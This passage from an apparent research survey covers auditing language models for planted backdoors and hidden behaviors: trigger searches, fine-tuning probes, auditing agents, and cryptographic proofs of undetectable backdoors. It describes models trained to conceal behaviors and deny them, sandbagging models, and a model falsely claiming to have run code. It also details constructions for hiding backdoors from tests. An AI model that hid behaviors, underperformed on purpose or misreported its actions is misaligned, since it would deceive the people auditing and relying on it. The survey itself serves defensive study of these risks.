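Here h is the model's activation at a chosen layer, and d is the direction in activation space that corresponds to refusing. They then calculate how the influence of the weights θ on B changes as the input x changes:

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

M is a very large matrix, and σ₁ is its largest singular value. The curvature ratio of a candidate string c compares the prompt with and without it:

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

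Suppose refusal, B, is the product of one weight θ and one input value x, so B = θx and the mixed derivative is 1. A jailbreak that lowers x from 2 to 0.5 reduces B but leaves the mixed derivative and the ratio at 1. A trigger that weakens the connection, so that B = 0.2θx, lowers both to 0.2.

The auditor keeps only candidates with a high success rate and a low ratio. In a plot, most of the jailbreak-like strings with success rates above 30% have ratios above 0.80, while nearly all the planted triggers have ratios below 0.80. According to the accompanying post, a vocabulary scan that combined the ratio with the refusal signal recovered 42% of planted triggers, while gradient-based search recovered none.

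The evidence for a clean separation is weaker than it looks in the plot. For planted triggers, the plot shows one point per model size, averaged over several kinds of attack, which could hide individual failures. The paper gives the cutoff as 0.70 in the text and 0.80 in the plot, and does not report how many jailbreaks each cutoff removes. An auditor would have to fix the cutoff in advance. The method also needs a direction for the suspected behavior, which is easier to obtain for refusal than for a behavior like writing subtly insecure code.

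### Benchmark shifts as evidence

Planting a backdoor can change a model's answers even when the trigger is absent. Hughes and colleagues compared backdoored models with clean ones fine-tuned on the same data minus the poisoned examples. Scores on three standard tests of reasoning and common sense mostly changed by no more than 2.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, changed by between −7.5 and +10 points. Backdoors that switched off refusals tended to lower the TruthfulQA score, and those that changed the model's tone tended to raise it.

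According to the study, an unusual TruthfulQA score can reveal tampering, but an auditor without a clean control cannot tell which scores are unusual. If a suspect model scores 55%, the auditor cannot know whether an honest fine-tune would have scored 45% or 54%. Comparing the suspect with its public base does not solve the problem, because honest fine-tuning can also move the score. The study avoided this problem by using matched clean fine-tunes, which the auditor lacks. Training intended to limit the backdoor's side effects had mixed success, since it often stopped the backdoor from working or damaged the model.

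### Triggers that are topics or situations

Listing tokens works poorly when no particular token is the trigger, but a trigger based on meaning can be easier to hit by accident. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama with the "Joe Biden" backdoor, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, on up to 97% of prompts. Their curvature ratios were between 0.14 and 0.22. The model had apparently learned to respond to prominent American politicians in general. An auditor who tried a few famous names would probably have found the backdoor, although not the exact trigger phrases.

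The Musk backdoor is harder to find because the feared behavior is about the trigger itself. An auditor worried about bias against public figures has to guess which figure, then judge whether the answers are unfair or just critical. Hughes and colleagues consider this backdoor the stealthiest attack in their benchmark, and they expect the most dangerous real triggers to be situations that a model recognizes rather than words.

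### Testing how easily a model learns the behavior

An auditor can also avoid the search for a trigger by training the suspect a little. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, reasoned that a model which already has a hidden behavior should need less training to show it openly. They fine-tune a copy of the suspect on a few hundred plain examples of the feared behavior, without any trigger, and update only a random fraction p of the trainable weights. The score is

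R = behavior after training a fraction p / behavior after training all of them

In the first experiment, five models based on Qwen3-8B misbehaved only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the answers. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten prompting attacks could not distinguish these models from clean twins. When the researchers trained 5% of the weights, each model learned its own misbehavior faster than its twin did. The difference disappeared when they trained too many weights, because any model could then learn the behavior, or too few, because neither model learned anything.

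This auditor has no clean twin to compare against, so Kane and colleagues also compared behaviors within each model. They trained each of the five models on all five kinds of misbehavior. Four models learned their own misbehavior almost as fully with 5% of the weights as with all of them, but this was not true of the other misbehaviors. The fifth model, which had a habit of leaving tasks unfinished, failed to learn even its own.

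The comparison also worked on a public model that nobody had deliberately altered. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it cannot run. When 5% of the adapter's weights were trained, R was 0.64 for this behavior and 0.00 for two others, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs. But developers train models to avoid the latter two behaviors, which may therefore be hard to teach to any model. An auditor should choose comparison behaviors that are about as hard to learn as the suspected one, and it isn't clear how to do that without a clean model.

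The examples need not match the suspected behavior exactly. The method distinguished seven other models with hidden behaviors from their base model, Qwen3-14B, using examples on related topics. For a model that was skeptical of AI legislation, the examples dismissed safety checks and urged rapid deployment. However, the researchers chose these seven models partly because their hidden behaviors were clear, and they have not established the method's error rates. A positive result also does not identify what triggers the behavior.

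*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which fine-tuning did less well. One team made models that underperformed on purpose, and a second team of auditors had to identify them. The auditors knew which behavior to look for, but classified only one of five models correctly, and two of five once they could train the models. Harmless quirks the first team added caused false alarms. Training was better at removing the problem than at detecting it, since training on a single correct demonstration from the right task restored the full ability of every sandbagging model.

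### Reading the update instead of the behavior

Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, also probe a suspect by light fine-tuning, but they examine the weight update instead of the model's answers. Their models are image classifiers. For each class, the auditor trains a small LoRA adapter to steer the model toward that class and measures two properties of the resulting update ΔW:

E = |ΔW| / |W|

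C = cosine similarity of ΔW and W

If the model already contains a shortcut to the class, the update should be small (low E) and well aligned with the existing weights (high C). The method standardizes both values across the classes and subtracts one from the other:

P = z(C) − z(E)

The class with the highest P is the suspected target. The other classes show what a normal P is, so the auditor does not need another model or any triggered images. The method requires a small set of clean images from the same kind of data, although one of its two probes generates its own images.

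When 20% of the training images were poisoned, the highest-scoring class was the attacker's target in 86.7% of the backdoored models. The score always ranks some class first, so the method accepts a single answer only when both probes agree on it. The probes also agreed on 12 of 48 clean models, a false-alarm rate of 25%. The rate was 41.7% on datasets with ten classes, partly because two probes are more likely to agree by chance when there are few classes.

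The method is much weaker against subtler attacks. At 1% poisoning, its list of suspected classes contained the target only 42% of the time, even though the list averaged about three of the ten classes. It also failed to single out the target for an attack that leaves all the training labels correct. Kane and colleagues' method is more useful for language models, which have no short list of classes to compare. An auditor would have to write examples of each suspected behavior instead.

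### Audits conducted by other models

Writing prompts and reading answers takes time, so researchers increasingly give the work to another language model. Petri, an open-source auditing agent, turns short instructions into long conversations with the suspect model and scores the transcripts for worrying behavior. These agents can also search for problems when the auditor doesn't have a particular behavior in mind.

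*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) tested this on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was further trained not to admit it. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, investigated each version 16 times and made ten guesses per investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

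| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and answers from a suspect steered toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and many user messages written by the suspect | 53.2% |
| Chat and many continuations of raw text | 58.0% |

Extra evidence sometimes made the agent perform worse. After reading Petri's summaries, it sent the suspect model fewer questions and often followed Petri's suggestions, many of which concerned sabotage. A stronger agent might use the same evidence better.

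Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of model, which had learned from documents describing its behavior, and 22.2% for the hardest type, which had learned from example conversations and then had stronger training against confessing. On the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

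The user messages sometimes revealed a trigger, much as leaked text does in Microsoft's scanner. One suspect gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When it wrote user messages, many of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then identified the behavior in 14 of 16 attempts. This model was trained to predict only the assistant's messages, so a model can apparently leak its trigger without having been trained to write it.

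These rates don't measure false alarms, because every model in the benchmark has a hidden behavior. An auditor who makes ten guesses about a model without one would also have ten suspicions to check.

### How much the auditor has to know

Knowing more about the feared behavior helps less than one might expect when the trigger is a situation. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 to encourage extreme actions that favored one politician, but only with users who already held extreme views. The behavior appeared in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it.

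Auditors then received increasing amounts of information. Five prompting techniques never detected the secret loyalty when the auditor knew only that such loyalties exist, or when the auditor also knew which situation activated it. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the techniques succeeded in 0% to 17% of attempts.

When the auditor knew both the politician and the situation, Petri elicited the behavior in 40% to 50% of conversations. But the smallest untrained Qwen model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of conversations, compared with 40% for its trained counterpart. An auditor who saw only the suspect model could easily have mistaken a weak model's general willingness to help with extreme requests for a planted loyalty.

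An auditor can create a control without a second model by changing the name in the prompts. When Lamerton and Roger tried five politicians on the 7-billion-parameter model, the prompting techniques brought out the behavior in 18% of attempts for the actual target and 4% to 8% for the others. This works only if the auditor's list of names includes the target, and long lists require many conversations. Testing 50 names in 20 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 20,000 conversations.

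### What a known base adds

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) measured how much the same agents improve when the auditor has the suspect's base model. They gave Llama-3.2-3B a hidden preference, for either owls or the soft drink Fanta, that appeared only when the topic came up. The table shows the share of 30 sessions in which each agent identified the preference.

| Hidden preference | Agent | Suspect alone | With the base model |
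|---|---|---|---|
| Owls | Petri | 37% | 70% |
| Owls | AuditBench agent | 13% | 30% |
| Fanta | Petri | 33% | 100% |
| Fanta | AuditBench agent | 17% | 67% |

In the last column, the researchers trained a small add-on to the base model to imitate the suspect on unrelated prompts. The add-on is too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it mostly copies the most consistent one. The preference then appears even in answers about other subjects, where an agent is more likely to notice it.

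Larger add-ons and full copies of the suspect helped much less, with Petri succeeding in at most 47% of sessions. The successful add-on works much like the system prompt the researchers used to create the preference, which may explain part of its advantage. The researchers report that this add-on also worked in some other settings, including after further training of the suspect.

Repeating the audit only partly makes up for not having the base. If each session has a 37% chance of finding the preference, ten independent sessions have a 99% chance of finding it at least once. But the sessions will also produce other candidate preferences, and an auditor who doesn't know the topic can't tell which candidate is right. Talaei and colleagues therefore advise against flagging a model after a single positive session.

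An auditor who knows the base model can also train an adapter that makes the suspect describe its own behavior. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a base model to have known behaviors, then trained one LoRA adapter that made each copy state its own behavior. With the adapter attached to the AuditBench models, the agent succeeded 59% of the time, about as often as with raw text continuation. The adapter also often produced false reports, especially when attached to the unmodified base model, which then described behaviors from the adapter's training examples.

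Shenoy and colleagues also tested a poisoned base. Their adapter correctly described two hidden behaviors in 22% and 26% of answers when the behavior was new to the suspect. The rates fell to 8% and 10% when the behavior was already in the base they had used to build the adapter.

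## What has been proved about undetectable backdoors

Khilar's penalized models escaped one particular test. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, an attacker could escape all tests, including ones nobody has invented yet. The proofs usually assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

### The guessing game

The proofs define undetectability through a game. A referee tosses a coin to decide whether to produce a model honestly or with the attacker's procedure, which also outputs a secret key for the backdoor. The tester receives the model and guesses which procedure made it. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, measure the tester's success as an advantage:

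advantage = |2 × Pr(correct guess) − 1|

A tester's advantage is 0 if it guesses at random and 1 if it is always right. A tester that flags 30% of backdoored models and 10% of honest ones is right 60% of the time, so its advantage is 0.2.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, introduced separate formal definitions of undetectability for testers with black-box access, who can only send queries, and testers with white-box access, who can read the weights. A backdoor that is undetectable through queries can be obvious to someone who reads the weights.

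The definitions also differ in how much the tester can compute. Under computational undetectability, the tester must finish in a reasonable time. The two procedures may produce quite different models, but no efficient test can find the difference. Under statistical undetectability, the tester has unlimited time, so the two procedures must produce nearly the same models with nearly the same probabilities. The best possible advantage is then the total variation distance:

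d = ½ Σ |P(model) − Q(model)|

P and Q give the probability of each possible model under honest and backdoored training, respectively. Suppose honest training produces models A, B and C with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and backdoored training produces them with probabilities 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. The distance between P and Q is 0.05, so even the best possible tester is right only 52.5% of the time.

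### Why more clean models do not help

Collecting honestly trained models, as the population classifiers described earlier do, does not help an auditor win this game. The tester already knows the honest training procedure, so if 100 clean models would help, an efficient tester could train 100 of its own and win without outside help. Collecting them does not help in the statistical version either. The 100 models have the same distribution whether or not the suspect has a backdoor, so adding them leaves the distance d unchanged.

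Population classifiers work when an attack makes the distribution of backdoored models differ from that of clean models. If the distributions match, adding more models to the population does not help. A trusted earlier version of the suspect model is more useful, because comparing it with the suspect may show that somebody changed the weights.

### A backdoor that queries cannot find

Goldwasser and colleagues' most general result uses digital signatures. The attacker holds a secret signing key, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but not produce one. The attacker takes any trained classifier h and adds a signature check:

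h̃(w, y, σ) = the answer chosen by y, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y); otherwise h(w, y, σ)

The three parts together form an ordinary input. In a loan application, σ could occupy the least important digits of the applicant's figures. An attacker with the signing key can change those digits to get the loan approved. If the signature has n bits, the attacker needs to change at most n + 1 bits of the input.

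Without the signing key, nobody can find in a reasonable time an input on which h̃ and h differ. A behavioral comparison therefore fails even if the auditor has the original clean model. Seeing other people's triggered inputs doesn't help, because each signature works only for its own message. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, an assumption that most of modern cryptography also depends on.

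The guarantee holds only for black-box access. Someone who examined the weights might notice the signature check, but still could not produce a working trigger.

### Backdoors hidden in random weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove white-box undetectability, but only for networks with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and never trained. In the main example, called random Fourier features, hidden unit i computes

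φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where gᵢ is a list of random weights and bᵢ is a random shift. Training adjusts only the output weights, which combine the hidden units into one sum. The sign of the sum determines the class.

The attacker chooses a secret list of numbers k and draws the random weights so that gᵢ · k is almost exactly a half-integer, such as 3.5, for every unit. Adding k to the input then shifts the angle inside each unit's cosine by almost exactly an odd multiple of π, such as 2π × 3.5 = 7π, which reverses the cosine's sign. The whole sum therefore changes sign, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

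Telling these weights from ordinary random ones would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. A similar construction for networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA. This is the problem of detecting a hidden direction, involving only a few coordinates, along which random data vary slightly more than usual.

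The attacker needs to control only the random numbers. The training code and data can be exactly what the customer specified, so an accurate build record of both would not rule out the backdoor. The customer would also have to supply the random numbers or verify how the developer generated them.

This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature one. A triggered input differs from the original by exactly k, so anyone who sees both can subtract the original to find k and add it to other inputs.

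### Obfuscated networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to any training method, provided that the honest developer obfuscates the finished network before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same job but is very hard to understand. A developer might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data.

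An attacker with the key can get a chosen answer by changing an input slightly, and seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone else make new ones. The proof assumes one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation. Kalavasis and colleagues also describe a version for language models. A prompt has no unimportant digits to change, so this version uses steganography, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text.

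Indistinguishability obfuscation is still far too inefficient for practical use. An obfuscated network would also stand out on Hugging Face, where developers publish ordinary weights.

### Trained image classifiers

Choudhary and colleagues extend white-box undetectability to trained image classifiers, including vision transformers. Their backdoor has a chosen payload. A faint pattern added to any image makes the model assign it to the attacker's class. The attack changes some columns of the last few layers:

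w̃ = w + η + ξs

Here w is an original column of weights, η is random noise spread over all its entries, s is a secret direction involving only a few entries, and ξ is a random number that sets the signal's size. The trigger pattern produces a signal along s, and each altered layer passes that signal on until it reaches the chosen class.

The proof compares this model with a clean one, w + η, which has only the noise added. Distinguishing the two amounts to solving the sparse PCA problem. Knowing the original weights w does not help, because after subtracting them the tester still has to distinguish η from η + ξs.

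But an auditor with the original model would at least see that someone had added noise to it. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector must pass the noise-only model because that model behaves like the original. An auditor could still reasonably reject both the noise-only model and the backdoored one, since ordinary fine-tuning does not add independent random noise to selected columns, so the theorem does not show that the backdoored model would pass as an honest fine-tune.

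In the experiments, the noise-only version of the ResNet-18 classifier was 86.8% accurate on one standard image set and the backdoored version 78.3%, a difference that the theorem does not predict. The proof applies in the limit of very wide layers, and the models tested may be too small for it. An auditor who knew the normal accuracy could often have told the two versions apart by measuring their accuracy. The vision transformer lost only 0.2 points on the same images, so this test would have been much less useful there. Three published backdoor detectors had an average advantage of just 0.12 across all the models.

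### A backdoor hidden from unlimited computation

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that some backdoors are undetectable even to a tester who can see the network's weights and has unlimited computing time. The network can have many layers, but the first must be a random matrix that has far fewer rows than columns and stays fixed during training. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences between their inputs too much.

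The attacker picks a secret list z of +1s and −1s, then draws each row of A at random on the condition that its product with z is almost zero. Adding z to any input x hardly affects the first layer's output:

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

For example, suppose A has the single row (0.8, −0.5, −0.3) and z is (1, 1, 1). A maps the inputs (5, 2, 7) and (6, 3, 8) to the same value, 0.9, so the rest of the network produces the same output for both.

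The backdoor therefore makes two different inputs produce almost the same output, but does not let the attacker choose that output. An attacker might use it to cause a false match in a system that compares images, while an honest developer could use z to prove ownership of the model.

Unlimited computation would not help a tester much, because honest networks contain such lists too. A matrix with n columns has 2ⁿ possible lists of +1s and −1s, and when n is much larger than the number of rows m, some of them almost certainly give a product near zero by chance. A tester could find one by searching, but that would not show that anyone had planted it. The attacker's only advantage is knowing a list that others cannot find in a reasonable time if lattice problems are hard.

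The two distributions differ by a distance of about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. Adding up the squared entries of the matrix is a simple test that comes close to the largest advantage this distance allows. The sum is mn on average for an honest matrix and about m less for a backdoored one. Bogdanov and colleagues' demonstration used 256 rows and 784 columns. The expected difference there is 256 and the standard deviation is about 630, which gives the test an advantage of about 0.16. With 100 times as many columns as rows, the advantage would fall to about 0.03.

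In small numerical experiments, the matches found with the key were about a billion times closer than the best ones found without it. But those experiments used products Az so small that the statistical guarantee does not hold. Bogdanov and colleagues think such backdoors may still escape every efficient test, but they have not proved it.

### Detecting, reconstructing and removing

Detecting a backdoor means deciding whether a model has one. Reconstructing it means learning the rule that separates triggers from other inputs, and removing it means obtaining a model without the behavior. A defender may be able to do one of these without the others. For example, someone who found the signature check in a model's weights could perhaps remove it, but could not learn to produce valid signatures.

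A defender can also remove a backdoor without detecting it. If the hidden weights are random, the defender can draw new ones and retrain the rest of the network. Goldwasser and colleagues propose another method, which runs the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. This neutralizes backdoors whose triggers change the input by much less than the noise does. An attacker who knows the noise level can use larger changes, and more noise makes the model less accurate. The method also requires numerical inputs, so it does not apply directly to text.

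### Why poisoned labels reveal their rule

The backdoors above require control of the weights or the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only poison training data has less power. Let V be the secret trigger rule, so V(x) is 1 when x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The poisoned dataset S contains m inputs labeled according to V, and V affects training only through S.

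The proof is short. Let B(model, x) be 1 if the model produces the payload on input x, and define

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

This procedure takes labeled examples and returns a function that predicts whether a new input is a trigger, so installing the backdoor is itself a way of learning V. The function is wrong only when the backdoor misfires:

error ≤ ε₁ Pr(V = 1) + ε₀ Pr(V = 0)

where ε₁ is the share of triggers on which the backdoor fails and ε₀ is the share of other inputs on which it fires. If those shares are 5% and 2%, and a tenth of inputs are triggers, the error is at most 2.3%.

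A defender with m labeled examples can run the same training and expect to learn an equally accurate rule. If no efficient method can learn V, no efficient poisoning can install it. The defender's model recognizes triggers but may not provide a readable description of the rule.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers below 1,024 as inputs. One rule checked whether the number at a secret position was at least 512, and the other checked a secret weighted sum of all 16, which is much harder to learn. The table shows accuracy at separating triggers from other inputs after training on 10,000 triggers. Guessing would give 50%.

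| Rule | Attacker's backdoor | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the weighted sum, the attacker's models partly memorized the training examples but learned nothing that worked on new ones. The easier rule was also secret, but secrecy alone did not protect it.

As Kaneko states, the theorem concerns reconstruction, not detection or removal. The defender must start with labeled triggers, and anyone who has thousands of them already knows that the backdoor exists. The result is more useful after an attack has been discovered, when the defender wants to block triggers that have not yet appeared. The proof also assumes that the defender can repeat the attacker's training, and in the experiments the defender started from the attacker's base model, which an auditor without a reference checkpoint may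 also lack.

Kaneko also tried to obtain the labeled examples with an existing trigger-search tool, which had to be given the payload. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the prompt. The tool's examples worked as well as correctly labeled ones when the trigger had one or two strings, but when it had ten, most attempts failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

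### When a defender can succeed

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study a defender who checks inputs while a model is in use. The attacker changes a function f into f*, which gives a different answer on one trigger input and on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs. The attacker's method must work for a trigger chosen at random. The defender receives f* and an input and must decide whether the input is the trigger.

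If the defender can learn functions of this kind from examples, a simple strategy works. The defender labels m random inputs with f*, trains a new function on them, and flags any input on which the two disagree. The training inputs probably include none that the attacker changed, so the new function learns the honest behavior. The chance of missing the trigger is at most

mε + e

where e is the new function's normal error rate. With 1,000 examples, an ε of one in a million and an error rate of 2%, the chance is 2.1%.

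Haselhorst and colleagues' stand-in reference works on a similar principle. The strategy's false alarms are a practical problem, because at an error rate of 2% it would flag about 20,000 of every million ordinary inputs. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who choose their triggers, as real attackers do.

Christiano and colleagues show that if computation is unlimited, defending against backdoors is exactly as hard as learning. If computation is limited, defense can be easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes of functions complex enough to include obfuscated programs.

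Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, ask whether one detector could work against every attacker. A detector has a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β. Flagging models at random gives α + β = 1, and the best possible test gives

α + β = 1 − d

where d is the total variation distance from the guessing game. If the detector knows nothing about the attacker, the same model could be honest in one situation and poisoned in another. The Spanish answers mentioned earlier, for example, could be a feature that a customer requested or a planted payload.

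Pichler and colleagues prove that such universal detection is impossible, except when the data have very few possible values. Detectors that make assumptions about the attack can still succeed. BAIT, for instance, assumes a nearly fixed payload, and Khilar's method assumes that the trigger contains a particular word.

### What happens to the guarantees in a derivative

The theorems apply to an audit only if the attacker controlled the right part of the model's production.

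| What the attacker controlled | What researchers have proved | What could help an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | The attacker can add a signature check that queries cannot find, or a hidden signal that efficient weight tests cannot find in very wide classifiers | A trusted original, which would show that the weights had changed |
| Random numbers used in training | The attacker can hide a backdoor in certain networks with untrained random layers | New random numbers from a trusted source, followed by retraining |
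| Labels of poisoned data | A defender can learn any trigger rule that the attacker can install | Enough labeled trigger examples |

White-box undetectability carries over to derivatives. Suppose an honest developer fine-tunes, merges or quantizes a poisoned base without knowing the key. If an efficient test could distinguish the result from the same derivative of a clean base, a tester could also distinguish the two bases by making the derivatives and running the test on them. This argument does not cover black-box undetectability, because a tester who can only send queries cannot make a derivative. Fine-tuning or rounding might damage a signature check and make it misfire on ordinary inputs.

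Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can protect any classifier built from simple threshold units against further training by gradient descent, so a backdoor in it would still work in a derivative trained this way. The attacker puts three identical copies of the network side by side and takes a majority vote. A small change to any one weight affects at most one vote, so the output stays the same. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to its separate effect on the output, so it changes nothing. But an auditor could spot the three copies, and a developer would notice that fine-tuning had no effect. The proof does not apply to language models, which use smoother units.

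The other backdoors are less protected against changes to the model. The cosine backdoor survives retraining of the output weights, but Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether it can survive changes to the random weights. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned their classifiers on 1% of the training data. On one image set, attacks on two of the three classifiers still succeeded at least 99% of the time after 20 passes. On another image set, the attack success rate for one classifier fell from 60.8% to 21.9%.

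Merging could weaken Choudhary and colleagues' backdoor without making it easier to detect. Averaging the backdoored model equally with the unaltered base halves both the noise and the signal in each column, so their ratio and the difficulty of detection stay the same. The averaging also weakens the trigger's signal after each altered layer.

Quantization could do more damage to Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor, which depends on Az being almost exactly zero. The rounding error in the 4-bit Mistral file described earlier was about 6% as large as the weights. Independent errors of that size would make Az about 6% as large as for a typical random list, which would remove most of the attacker's advantage.

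### Where the proofs stop short of language models

None of these theorems shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor from white-box testers in an ordinary language model. The cosine construction has only one hidden layer, and Choudhary and colleagues' proof covers the final layers of image classifiers. Bogdanov and colleagues' proof requires a random first layer that never changes, whereas developers normally train the first layer of a language model. Kalavasis and colleagues' proof covers language models, but only if honest developers also obfuscate their models.

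Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic checks into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. According to Kaneko, they claim that nobody without the key can make the payload appear. This is weaker than white-box undetectability, because an auditor might still notice the check in the weights.

No theorem guarantees that an auditor can detect a backdoor in a language model, either. Most of the backdoors in the experiments described earlier came from poisoned training data. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that data poisoning usually leaves too many statistical traces to meet their definition of undetectability, but they do not prove this or provide a test that would find those traces in every model.
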